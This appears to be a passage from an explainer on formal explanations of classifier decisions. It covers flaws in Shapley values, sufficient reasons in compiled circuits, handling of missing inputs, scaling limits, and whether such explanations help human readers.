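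The minus sign at least shows that being new counted against the applicant, but in other cases the sign doesn't help. Suppose an insurer puts every home with an alarm in price band 1. Homes without one go in band 0 if the building has a guard and in band 4 if it doesn't. For a home with both, the alarm alone forces band 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average band is 1.5. Learning about the alarm first lowers the expected band by 0.5, and learning about it after the guard raises it by 0.5, so the alarm's Shapley value is 0. The guard's value is −0.5, even though the guard is irrelevant once a home has an alarm.

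Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that they divide up the difference between this prediction and the average one, and knowing about the guard does lower the expected price band. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't justify using the ranking to tell customers what decided their price.

Another reply is to keep Shapley's method but change the value it divides among the features. A set of known features can count as 1 if it forces the decision and 0 otherwise, so irrelevant features always score zero. The alarm gets all the credit, and the bank applicant's job, savings and record get a third each. These scores no longer show how strongly a feature shifts the average prediction, so an auditor who also wants to know that needs a second set of scores.

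### Pixels, partial inputs and large networks

A proof can be short without explaining much. For one image of a zero, Shi and colleagues found that three white pixels guarantee that the network classifies the image as a zero, whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. They then drew a one that kept those three pixels white, and the network classified it as a zero. This helps an auditor looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't show a user what kinds of images the network generally classifies as zeros. Reasons can also be long, even when every feature has a clear meaning. Each of the House classifier's 506 distinct sufficient reasons contained between 9 and 13 of the 16 votes.

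*ReasonX* (2026) points out that sufficient reasons are also undefined when some input values are missing, because different ways of filling them in may lead to different decisions. A bank that decides before all the documents arrive would need a different kind of explanation, such as the probabilistic one.

Size is the main obstacle to compilation. Zhang and Darwiche's 2026 tests went up to only 30 features, and 62 of their 554 problems were still unfinished after four hours. The digit networks had more inputs, but only two small filter layers and one output neuron. For a larger network, an auditor can skip compilation and use a logical solver to answer single questions, such as whether changing five pixels could reverse a particular decision. Shi and colleagues expect this approach to scale better, but computing average robustness, or anything else that involves counting, still requires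 a compiled circuit or an approximation.

The experiments on compiled classifiers and probabilistic explanations measured sizes, running times and probabilities. They did not test whether someone who reads a sufficient reason can predict the classifier's next decision. In the earlier experiments with sets of rules, longer explanations made people slower and less accurate. This suggests that an explanation with two features and 95% certainty may help a reader more than a proof with nine features.
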